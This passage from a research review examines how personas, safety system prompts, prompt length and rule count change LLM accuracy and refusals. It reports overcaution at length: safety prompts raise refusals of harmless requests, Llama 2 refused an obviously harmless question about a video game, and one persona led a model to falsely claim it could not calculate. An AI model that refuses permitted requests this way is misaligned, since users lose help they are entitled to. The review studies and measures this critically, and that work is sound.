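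But the conflict explanation fits these examples better than it fits the overall results. If expert elaboration displaces the constraints, the models that gained the most expert depth should have lost the most on constraints. Llama-3.3-70B gained only one point in expert depth, yet it lost more on constraints than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing and still lost 17 points. Fixed closing phrases were also among the constraints with the largest losses, though ending with a set sentence seems compatible with an analyst's role. Longer answers don't explain the loss either. When Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, the odds ratio for meeting a constraint with a role changed only from 0.124 to 0.127.

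So some of the loss may occur because the role draws the model's attention away from the constraints, even where the two are compatible. One could test this by telling the model that the constraints apply to every word of its response and override the role. If that restored the original accuracy, the model had only given the constraints too little weight. Unrelated text of the same length would be a useful control here too.

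### Personas with a social identity

Some personas describe a person's race, religion or disability instead of a job. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested four models with 19 such personas on 24 sets of questions, mostly from MMLU. Their main model was the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. They compared each persona with the persona "a human", which scored about the same as no persona.

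Accuracy fell by more than 35% in relative terms (for example, from 60% to below 39%) for "a physically-disabled person" and "a religious person". The personas of a man, a woman and a Caucasian person caused no significant loss. When asked directly, the model answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability, but in the role of a disabled person it sometimes responded with an apology that it could not do calculations. Refusals like this made up 58% of that persona's errors. They made up less than 11% for the personas based on race, gender and politics, so checking only for refusals would miss most of those personas' errors.

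The wording of the prompts probably made the drops larger. One of the three instructions was that the model's answers "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and the other two also required it to stay true to the role. Being religious doesn't make anyone worse at chemistry, so the drop is still a real loss of accuracy, but a plain "You are a religious person" might cause a smaller one. The choice of instruction alone made a considerable difference, with the average drop for the disabled persona at 53% under one instruction and 40% across all three.

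Gupta and colleagues also found that the problem was less common in GPT-4-Turbo, where 42% of the personas lowered accuracy significantly on at least one set of questions, compared with 80% in the June version of ChatGPT-3.5.

*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B on multi-step tasks: household chores in a simulated home, online shopping, shell commands, database queries and a card game. Before each task, a user message assigned the model one of 23 personas, followed by a scripted reply accepting it. The baseline had neither message.

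In the headline result, DeepSeek-V3's score fell 26.2 points, from 71.2 to 45.0, when it played the card game as a person from Africa. Nearly all the losses were in that game, where scores fell by more than ten points on average across the three models and six racial or geographic personas. On the other four benchmarks, the average score rose by about half a point, and no single change exceeded 6.3 points.

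Cao and colleagues attribute the changes to social stereotypes, but their results don't fit that explanation well. Qwen3's largest drop in the card game, 23.8 points, came with the "White" persona. They cite GPT-4o-mini's lower score on household chores with a male persona, which was 88% of its baseline. Scores on that benchmark move in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 tasks, so the male persona probably failed three more than the baseline did. They report no margins of error. They also didn't test a neutral persona such as "a person", so it is impossible to tell whether the identity lowered the scores or any role would have.

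Even trivial personal details can lower a model's accuracy. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models a name, such as Gustavo or Fatima, or a favorite color, and tested them on 27 tasks. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. They scored each model by its worst result among twelve names or six colors, which tends to exaggerate the harm. But they also found a significant drop in a regression over all the names and colors, and larger models were no more robust. If a favorite color can lower accuracy, a drop under a racial persona is weak evidence of a racial stereotype unless the experimenters compare it with irrelevant personas.

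Similar effects appear when the prompt gives the user an identity. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told two models the nationality, gender and experience level of the developer they were assisting, then gave them programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's solve rate averaged 1.54 percentage points lower than with a neutral prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved by 3.4 to 5.7% with each of the 18 descriptions, so including a description probably affected its results more than who was described.

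### Personas with low ability

A teacher might want a model to imitate a struggling student. Basil and colleagues found that personas such as a toddler often lowered accuracy on difficult benchmarks. But a short description of a weaker student may have almost no effect on easier material.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked six models to take a Norwegian reading test as a typical fifth-grade student who "may not always answer correctly". Real students in grades four to six got 68.7% of the questions right. GPT-5.4 got 97.4%, Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5%, and the lowest-scoring model got 95.6%. Balog and Bakken don't report comparison scores for the models answering as themselves, but a score can't exceed 100%, so the persona can't have lowered any model's score by more than 4.4 points.

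A persona's education level had a modest effect on accuracy in experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. They tested six levels, from "uneducated" to graduate, and each step up added about 0.7 points. The total difference of about 3.5 points is probably far smaller than the gap between real people with those levels of education.

Models can do much worse when the prompt describes the mistakes they should make. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that a one-sentence description of a student with below-average math performance made no difference to the output. They then wrote a detailed prompt that listed typical difficulties, such as careless addition and second-guessing, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. With this prompt, accuracy on 100 grade-school math problems fell by 28.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 25.0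 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18.3 for GPT-4o.

OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, wrote in the hesitant style of a weak student but stayed at 99% accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% with no persona to 27% when the researchers asked it to check its answer against the persona and revise it.

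## Do safety system prompts make models refuse harmless requests?

In tests, safety prompts usually make models refuse more harmless requests. They also make models refuse more harmful ones. A prompt could do this by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it more willing to refuse anything that looks dangerous. The evidence so far suggests that safety prompts mostly make models more willing to refuse.

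### Early results from XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested two open models with and without a system prompt that stressed safety, using its set of 250 harmless questions, such as how to gut a fish or how to build a weapon in Minecraft.

| Model | System prompt | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | none | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta's original prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
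| Mistral 7B | none | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |

In a partial refusal, the model both refuses and answers. When asked about killing time at the airport, for example, Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested some pastimes. System prompts raised the total number of full and partial refusals from 74 to 149 for Llama 2 and from 4 to 47 for Mistral. Three of the researchers classified the answers by hand, so the differences don't depend on a judge model.

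The 74 refusals that remained without a prompt must come from Llama 2's training. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to an oversensitivity to certain words, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same side effect when developers train models to be safer. But Llama 2 sometimes refused even when it had recognized that a question was harmless. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it answered that it could not explain how to harm anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life".

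The safety prompt also made Mistral 7B comply with fewer harmful requests. Without it, the model complied with even the most dangerous of the 200 in XSTest. Mistral introduced the prompt after the researchers reported how readily the model helped with such requests. Meta stopped recommending its own system prompt after criticism, including an early version of the study.

### Two reasons why refusals might rise

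Suppose a safety prompt raises the share of harmful requests that a model refuses from 72% to 80%. The model may have become better at recognizing harmful requests, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates these possibilities using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals.

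Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and FA (for "false alarms") the share of harmless ones. Discriminability, d′, and the refusal criterion, c, are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If a prompt changes these rates to 93% and 31%, d′ is still 2 but c falls to −0.5, because the model refuses more often without separating harmful from harmless requests any better. If the rates change to 93% and 7%, d′ rises to 3 and c stays at 0.

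We can picture the model as giving each request a danger score and refusing every request that scores above a cutoff. The scores of harmless requests form one bell curve, and those of harmful requests form another with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′, and the cutoff's position relative to their midpoint is c. When c is lower, the model refuses more requests, both harmless and harmful.

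This is a statistical description of behaviour, and a model may not contain any such score. It also assumes that both curves have the same width. If they don't, moving the cutoff alone can change the calculated d′. The measure also doesn't show whether a model recognizes that a request is harmless. Llama 2 recognized the video game but refused anyway, and that refusal still lowered its d′.

### Thirteen models and 72 prompts

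Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 prompts in eight families, each with a different priority. "Answer" prompts favor direct help, and "refuse" prompts favor preventing harm. Three other families tell the model to ask about unclear requests, rely on sufficient evidence or offer a safe alternative. The remaining three cover how to handle quoted text, untrusted sources and conflicting instructions. Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level.

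They tested 13 models. They gave ten open models 600 harmful requests (400 from the HarmBench benchmark and 200 from XSTest) and 250 harmless ones, also from XSTest. Because of the cost, they gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each.

The table below gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors.

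| Factor | Effect on c | Effect on d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.188 | 0.014 |

The choice of model had by far the largest effect on both c and d′. Prompt family affected c much more than d′. The average c was 0.553 under "answer" prompts and 0.302 under "refuse" prompts, and c was lower under "refuse" prompts for all 13 models.

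Llama-3.3-70B has a d′ of about 2.3. If a model's d′ stays at 2.3 while its c falls from 0.553 to 0.302, it refuses about 80% of harmful requests, up from 72%, and 7.3% of harmless ones, up from 4.4%. For every thousand requests of each kind, that is 77 more correct refusals and 29 more wrong ones.

The prompts also had some effect on d′, which averaged significantly higher under "answer" prompts (2.46) than under "evidence" prompts (2.25). With c held at its overall average of about 0.43, this drop lowers correct refusals from 79% to 75% and raises false refusals from 4.8% to 5.9%. This effect is roughly 40% as large as that of switching from "answer" to "refuse" prompts. But most other pairs of prompt families did not differ significantly in d′, and the direction of the differences varied between models. A developer therefore can't rely on any of these prompts to make a model better at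 distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

### How far these results can be trusted

The study compares prompts with one another, so it doesn't measure how much helpfulness a model loses when a safety prompt is added. Gupta and Tanwisuth also ran the models without a system prompt, but they left those runs out of the statistical analysis because a missing prompt has no level of clarity. An "answer" prompt is a poor substitute for having no prompt, since it pushes the model towards answering.

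There is too little data to rank the three frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′ (4.08), ahead of GPT-6 Astra (3.14) and Claude Opus 5.5 (2.88). But only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered were harmful, so a different outcome on one of those eight would change H by 12.5 points. The main finding holds without these models. Among the ten open models, prompt family had an even larger effect on c (0.360) and a smaller one on d′ (0.063).

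The scoring is another weakness. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and it received each response without the request. One person checked 105 responses from the frontier models and agreed with the final automated label on 69% of them. The automated label matched the person's on 18 of the 21 responses the person labeled as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 where the person judged that the model had limited its help and offered a safe alternative. Six of those 27 had the automated label "refusal".

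That matters because Gupta and Tanwisuth don't count a safe alternative as a refusal. Turning down a dangerous request and suggesting something harmless should therefore lower H, although the model's developer would probably be satisfied with that response. How often such responses lower H in the data depends partly on the judge's mistakes.

Counting false refusals also misses some of the lost helpfulness, because a model can withhold an answer without refusing. About a third of responses to all the requests, including some about conflicting instructions, asked for clarification. Models complied with 41.0% of requests under the clearest prompts and 46.0% under the vaguest, but refusals were only 2.9 points higher under the clearest. Some of the clarifying questions may have been justified, but a user who gets one after making a clear, harmless request has to answer it before getting any help.

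### One safety prompt on two models

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) includes the baseline that Gupta and Tanwisuth's statistics lack. The paper tests a system prompt, also called PsychoSafe, written for conversations about suicide, drug use, violence, weapons and sexual crimes. The prompt tells the model to decline gently, suggest a self-help step suited to the person's situation, name a helpline and close with a message of hope. The tests use XSTest and two Qwen models. The d′ and c values below follow from the paper's refusal rates and the formulas above.

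| Model | System prompt | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | none | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | "You are a helpful assistant" | 63.0% | 12.4% | 1.49 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | PsychoSafe | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | none | 59.5% | 13.6% | 1.34 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | "You are a helpful assistant" | 62.5% | 14.4% | 1.38 | 0.37 |
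| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | PsychoSafe | 67.0% | 27.6% | 1.03 | 0.08 |

Compared with no system prompt, PsychoSafe made Qwen3.5-27B refuse 39 more of the 200 harmful requests and 27 more of the 250 harmless ones. Its d′, which measures how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, rose by 0.15, but the standard error of that change is about 0.19 if we treat the runs as separate samples. The drop in c, its threshold for refusing, is about five standard errors. The apparent gain in d′ also disappears when PsychoSafe is compared with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which raised d′ to 1.49 without adding any false refusals.

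The trade-off was much worse on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where the same prompt produced 15 more correct refusals and 35 more false ones. d′ fell by 0.30, but that is only about 1.7 standard errors, so this change too could be due to chance. c clearly fell in both models. The prompt caused many false refusals in both, even though it includes instructions to answer educational questions about sensitive topics and to use context to work out what the person intends.

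The absolute values of d′ are less reliable than the changes. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model from the same family, refused 99.5% of XSTest's harmful requests and 4.0% of its harmless ones in its default setting, which gives a d′ of about 4.3. It is unlikely to be so much better than its successors at telling the two apart, so some of the gap probably comes from how the two teams scored the answers. For example, a response that rejects the premise of a hateful question may count as a refusal in one study and as an answer in another. Barmina and colleagues used the same judge model and instructions throughout, which makes their comparisons between prompts more reliable than their absolute rates. But even a consistent judge might treat a response with a helpline number differently from a plain answer.

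PsychoSafe also lowered accuracy on one of two ordinary benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, Qwen3.5-27B scored 63.8% with no system prompt, 62.1% with a prompt calling it "a helpful assistant" and 57.1% with PsychoSafe. Each score has a standard error of only half a point, so chance can't explain the drop. On MMLU, PsychoSafe made almost no difference (84.4% without it, 85.1% with it).

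### Is the length of the prompt responsible, or its content?

PsychoSafe is far longer than "You are a helpful assistant", so its effect could come from its content or its length. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results on prompt clarity seem relevant here. The two researchers compared vague prompts, explicit prompts with conditions for applying the rule, and explicit prompts that also say what to do when the right response is unclear. The average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). For a model with a d′ of 2.3, the full drop in c raises correct refusals from 74% to 78% and false refusals from 4.9% to 6.5%.

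But the clearer prompts are also longer and more likely to mention refusal. The vaguest "refuse" prompt is "Be safety-first when responding", while one of its most detailed counterparts has 38 words. Some form of "refuse" or "decline" appears in 15 of the 24 most detailed prompts but in none of the 24 vague ones. Even in the "answer" family, a vague prompt that only asks the model to be directly helpful becomes a detailed one that tells it to refuse clearly harmful requests. One would expect such instructions to lower c. The clarity result therefore can't show whether clarity, length or the mention of refusal made the difference.

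Hu and colleagues varied the length of a single safety persona. On 79 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which collects attempts to get around a model's safety training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 53.2% at baseline. "You are a safety monitor." raised this by 8.9 points, and a description of about 150 tokens raised it by 17.7 points, to 70.9%. These gains amount to 7 and 14 extra refusals. The difference between them is about 1.2 standard errors if we treat the runs as separate samples, which is weak evidence for their conclusion that longer personas help more.

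The long version also adds instructions to consider the intent behind a request, keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", and avoid refusing benign requests unnecessarily. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the model followed that last instruction, since all three of their safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests. A persona that made the model refuse everything would have scored 100%, so their results can't show whether the Safety Monitor made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more likely to refuse.

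The other personas provide a rough control for prompt length, because each was written in the same three lengths. Averaged over all twelve personas, Qwen2.5-7B refused 53.2% of the JailbreakBench prompts, slightly less than the 55.7% it refused with its default system prompt. With the Safety Monitor, the persona matched to safety, it refused 69.6%. If extra text alone made a model refuse more, personas such as the writer and the mathematician should have raised the average. The control is only rough because the twelve include the Safety Monitor and a "compliant assistant" that probably lowered the refusal rate.

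The effect also depended on the model. With the matched persona, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on JailbreakBench rose from 19.0% to 29.1%, while Mistral-7B's stayed at 68.4%. The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused none of these prompts in any condition. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation had erased their safety training, so a persona had nothing to strengthen.

A preliminary test by Qi and colleagues gives clearer evidence that a system prompt's content matters. They gave Qwen3-8B short system prompts and measured refusals on three sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. One prompt asked for a helpful assistant "prioritizing helpfulness over safety", and another for a harmless assistant "prioritizing safety over helpfulness". Stressing safety made over-refusal worse, and length can't explain that because both prompts are ten words long and almost identical in structure.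 But the test included no harmful requests, which is the opposite of the gap in Hu and colleagues' test.

These experiments make it likely that a safety prompt's content affects refusals more than its length does. Length could still have a smaller effect, and adding neutral text to a short safety rule would test this.

### When some over-refusal is worth accepting

A lower criterion can be the right choice if harmful answers are costly enough. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest designing prompts whose criterion reflects the relative costs of harmful compliance and false refusal. Signal detection theory gives a formula for this. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, and let K be the number of false refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. A request at the cutoff should be one for which refusing and answering have the same expected cost. In the bell-curve model, this happens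 when

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p) / (pK)]

If harmful requests become more common or more damaging, the best c falls. The table shows some results for a d′ of 2.3 when one request in a hundred is harmful.

| False refusals as bad as one harmful answer (K) | Best c | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.0 | 88% | 13% |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 98% | 44% |

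The developer of a recipe service might reasonably aim for the top row. If a single answer could help someone build a weapon, a developer might accept many more false refusals. But at the criterion in the bottom row, a model that can't separate harmful from harmless requests well refuses nearly half of the harmless ones.

If one request in ten is harmful, as might happen on a service for people in crisis, the XSTest figures imply that the PsychoSafe prompt would make Qwen3.5-27B refuse about five more harmless requests for every additional harmful one it refused. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the number would be about 17. A developer could sensibly use the prompt with the first model but not the second. Both numbers are probably too high for ordinary traffic, because XSTest's harmless questions are meant to look dangerous and most real ones don't.

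The benefit also depends on how people phrase harmful requests. On 403 plainly worded unsafe instructions from another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, the long PsychoSafe prompt did no better than a generic "helpful assistant" prompt. Qwen3.5-27B complied with 13.6% of the instructions with PsychoSafe, 13.2% with the generic prompt and 17.1% with no system prompt. PsychoSafe did help when the researchers disguised the requests through persuasion, translation, ciphers and other rewording, with average compliance of 19.0%, compared with 25.4% in each of the other two conditions.

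Barmina and colleagues add that a refusal can itself be useful. A judge model rated answers to 500 prompts from the five risk areas and found that 95.2% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers pointed to outside help with PsychoSafe, compared with 64.8% under the generic prompt. A mistaken refusal may do less damage if it includes a suitable helpline than if it is blunt, but they did not study how real users respond, and they warn that badly judged refusals could increase distress. Someone who asks a factual question about suicide for a school essay, or out of worry for a friend, may still need the answer.

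Developers who don't want to accept this trade-off have other options. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports fewer false refusals after training on explanations without the refusal statements, Qi and colleagues adjust word choice during generation, and activation steering can weaken refusals directly. Choosing a different model may be simpler. Among the open models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on the same 850 requests, Llama-3.1-8B had a d′ of 1.79 and Google's Gemma-4-31B had a d′ of 3.02. At the average criterion for "refuse" prompts, Llama would refuse 72% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones, while Gemma would refuse 89% and 3.5%.

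## Does a long system prompt lower accuracy by its length alone?

A longer system prompt usually has more rules to obey and more material unrelated to the user's question, as well as more tokens, and each of these can lower accuracy. Extra tokens lower accuracy most in small or older models, or when the text is far longer than an ordinary system prompt. Current models reason less after even a few hundred extra tokens, but there is little evidence that so few make them less accurate.

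*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), gives a rough idea of ordinary prompt length. Its instructions average 1,723 words, or roughly 2,300 tokens, and contain about 12 constraints each. They come from real applications and combine a system prompt with a user's request, according to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Other system prompts, such as one-sentence personas, are much shorter.

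### Extra text without extra rules

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, tested lengths close to these. They wrote true-or-false questions that require combining two facts, for example that Ethan is in John's living room and that John's living room has a marble floor. They padded each question to between 250 and 3,000 tokens. Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost more than half their advantage over chance.

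Most of the padding was irrelevant text taken from books or other questions. To separate the effect of length from that of irrelevance, Levy and colleagues also padded questions with repeated copies of the two relevant paragraphs. Accuracy still fell with length, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant text. Accuracy was often highest when the relevant paragraphs came last, and a user's question is in roughly that position when it follows a system prompt. A 3,000-token system prompt would therefore probably have lowered these models' accuracy by less than the 24-point average.

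Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, used more padding and checked whether the model could still find the relevant text. They split each problem into its facts and its question, and inserted either essays or blank spaces between the two. In another version, they put the spaces before the whole problem, where a system prompt would be. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 7,500 tokens of padding:

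| Model | Task | Essays between | Spaces between | Spaces before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adding three listed numbers | −59.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | −5.4 | −4.7 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | −21.4 | −15.9 | −12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | −20.1 | −12.2 | −7.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Adding three listed numbers | −44.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | −27.2 | −12.0 | −7.9 |
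| Mistral-7B | MMLU | −13.9 | −9.2 | −5.5 |
| Mistral-7B | HumanEval | −17.7 | −4.9 | −6.7 |

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and Du and colleagues supplied them with worked steps. Across the eight rows, essays lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points, while the same number of blank tokens lowered it by 9, so most of the drop came from the padding's content. Blank space before the problem, the closest match to a system prompt, still lowered accuracy by 7 points. Some of that drop may not come from length, because thousands of consecutive spaces are an unusual input that may itself disturb a model.

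Accuracy fell even though the models could still copy out the problem word for word, which Du and colleagues tested separately. With 30,000 tokens of essays added, Llama copied 97% of MMLU questions perfectly, the same share as without padding, but its accuracy on MMLU fell by 24.2 points.

Another experiment hid the padding so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, and accuracy still fell. But the hidden tokens still separated the facts from the question. A system prompt comes before both, so this result may not apply to it.

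Larger models did better. With spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost 2.1 points on MMLU at 7,500 tokens and 1.0 at 30,000, but it lost 7.0 on GSM8K at both lengths. Gemini 2.0 improved by 7.7 points on GSM8K at 7,500 tokens. A Claude model's MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6% at 30,000 tokens, well below the 25% that guessing would give, so it had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

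### Do recent reasoning models have the same problem?

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five newer models that write a long chain of thought before answering. They put a long excerpt from Shakespeare's plays before each problem in the user's message. The problems came from GPQA Diamond and from IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level math problems.

| Model | Olympiad accuracy, without → with Shakespeare | Reasoning length | GPQA accuracy, without → with Shakespeare | Reasoning length |
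|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | −43% | 85.1% → 82.1% | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | −32% | 84.1% → 82.6% | −44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | −51% | 78.3% → 57.6% | −66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% → 80.3% | −14% | 89.6% → 89.6% | −16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | −21% | 81.6% → 78.0% | −31% |

All five models reasoned less on both benchmarks and lost accuracy on the olympiad problems. Any one of the smaller drops could be due to chance, since an unpaired difference on 400 problems has a standard error of about three points. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the problems 50 times each with Gemma and gpt-oss, the losses were concentrated on the medium and hard ones.

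The models mostly cut the checking that follows a first answer. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning on MATH-500, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12% and the part after it by 36%. To test whether the added text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished chains of thought and had the model write 64 new ones, with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the new tokens 21% of the time with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. The reasoning before the new tokens was identical, so the difference must come from the added text.

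A few hundred tokens were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH-500 by 18%. This is the most relevant result for ordinary system prompts, but shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy. Gemini's reasoning on GPQA shrank by 16% with no change in accuracy.

Recent models also have little trouble finding a fact in text of this length. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about details of a fictional universe described in the prompt. All five answered at least 98% of the questions correctly with descriptions of up to 64,000 tokens. They did worse on questions that contained a false statement, such as a wrong diameter for a star. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer none of these at 2,000 tokens, 14% at 16,000 and 70% at 64,000.

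### From 30,000 tokens to 2,000

Accuracy did not fall in proportion to length in tests by Du and colleagues, so the loss from a 2,000-token prompt may not be a fifteenth of the loss from a 30,000-token one. With 3,750 tokens of blank spaces between the facts and the question, Llama lost 11.5 points on MMLU. With 30,000 it lost 20.2, so more than half of the loss came with the first eighth of the padding. On GSM8K it lost only 0.4 points at the shorter length and 7.0 at the longer.

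The early loss on MMLU may be due more to how the test was run than to length. Du and colleagues told the model to give only the number of the correct option, and a persona of a few words can also lower MMLU scores when the model has to answer immediately. GSM8K is probably a better guide to reasoning, and the loss there was negligible at the shorter length.

*Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K drops significantly once prompts exceed 500 tokens. But longer prompts usually contain more instructions too, so such a drop is evidence about length only if the added text contains no new instructions. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that five models failed more often on problems with longer prompts, but this correlation may exist because longer problems are harder.

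Adding 2,000 tokens to a system prompt probably lowers a current model's accuracy only slightly on easy questions. On hard problems it could lower accuracy by a few points, because models lose the most accuracy there when they cut their checking short. This estimate assumes that text has the same effect in a system prompt as in the user's message, but the effects can differ. When Eliav moved a block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, Claude Haiku's compliance rose by 6.6 points and Gemini Flash's fell by 8.7.

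### More rules to obey

Adding a rule to a prompt can make a model less likely to follow the rules already there. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. Each word was a separate rule, and a program checked the result. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were almost perfect up to at least 150 rules, but no model followed more than 68% of the rules when there were 500.

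Those limits are out of date. In May 2026, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported an informal rerun of the test by Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems. Arize first tested three of the original models again and got similar curves. Newer models included every required word at 500 rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss some at about 750 rules, while GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words at up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

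Eliav's results look far worse. The task was to write a short essay following 10 to 160 rules, and a response passed only if it met all of them. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 93.8% of the time with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and never with 80. None of the other four models passed more than 2% of the time with 80 rules.

Much of the difference comes from counting a response as a pass only if it follows every rule. If a model follows each of N rules with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability p^N. A model that follows each rule 98% of the time would therefore pass 78% of the time with 12 rules and 20% with 80. Whether a developer should score individual rules or whole responses depends on whether one broken rule ruins the response.

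Eliav's rules were also harder to combine. Five of them appeared in every prompt: a range for the word count, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Eliav reports that the collapse by 80 rules also appears when only the five fixed rules are counted. Sonnet 5 met those five in at least 93.8% of responses with 10 rules, so the added rules must have interfered. Some of the conflict may be unavoidable, because dozens of required words make it harder to keep a short essay within its word limit. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found that compliance collapsed in all three models it tested with random sets of up to 20 instructions. It distinguishes combinations that are impossible by design from possible ones that a model fails to reconcile.

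Neither Jaroslawicz and colleagues nor Eliav held the length of the prompt fixed as they added rules. Kutomanov came closer to separating the effect of length from that of the number of rules. Models had to replace certain words in a meaningless text according to a list, and Kutomanov used a statistical model of 642,430 replacements to estimate separate effects for the number of rules, the length of the text and the share of words to replace. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, could handle 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but only about half as many when it had to replace every word. Kutomanov also describes an experiment in which Wang and Sun did hold length fixed. Models read a stream of updates and then had to give the latest value of each item. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two items, but was right less than 5% of the time with 46.

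Compliance can fall well before a prompt reaches 80 rules. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed 88% of its instructions when given two and 66% when given ten. On AGENTIF, which has about 12 constraints per task, even the best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions, according to Kutomanov. If failures were independent, a model that followed each constraint about 90% of the time would get that result.

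### Do extra rules make the answer itself worse?

Besides breaking rules, a model given many of them might answer the user's question less well. Jaroslawicz and colleagues had a judge model rate the coherence of the business reports, and found no clear decline for any model except o3 and o4-mini. With 500 rules, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a required one. Coherence is a low standard, though, because a coherent report can still contain mistakes.

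Tasks with an answer key give more reason for concern. *SciMIF* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B on science questions and found them generally more accurate without added constraints. Kutomanov cites a 2026 study by Mittal in which a single rule about the form of the answer lowered one model's GSM8K accuracy from 93% to 27%. One rule adds very little text, so length can't explain a drop that large.

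### Long safety prompts

Safety prompts combine all of these changes. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied length and content together, as did Hu and colleagues, and the padding experiments used no safety prompts, so the share of extra refusals that comes from length alone is unknown.

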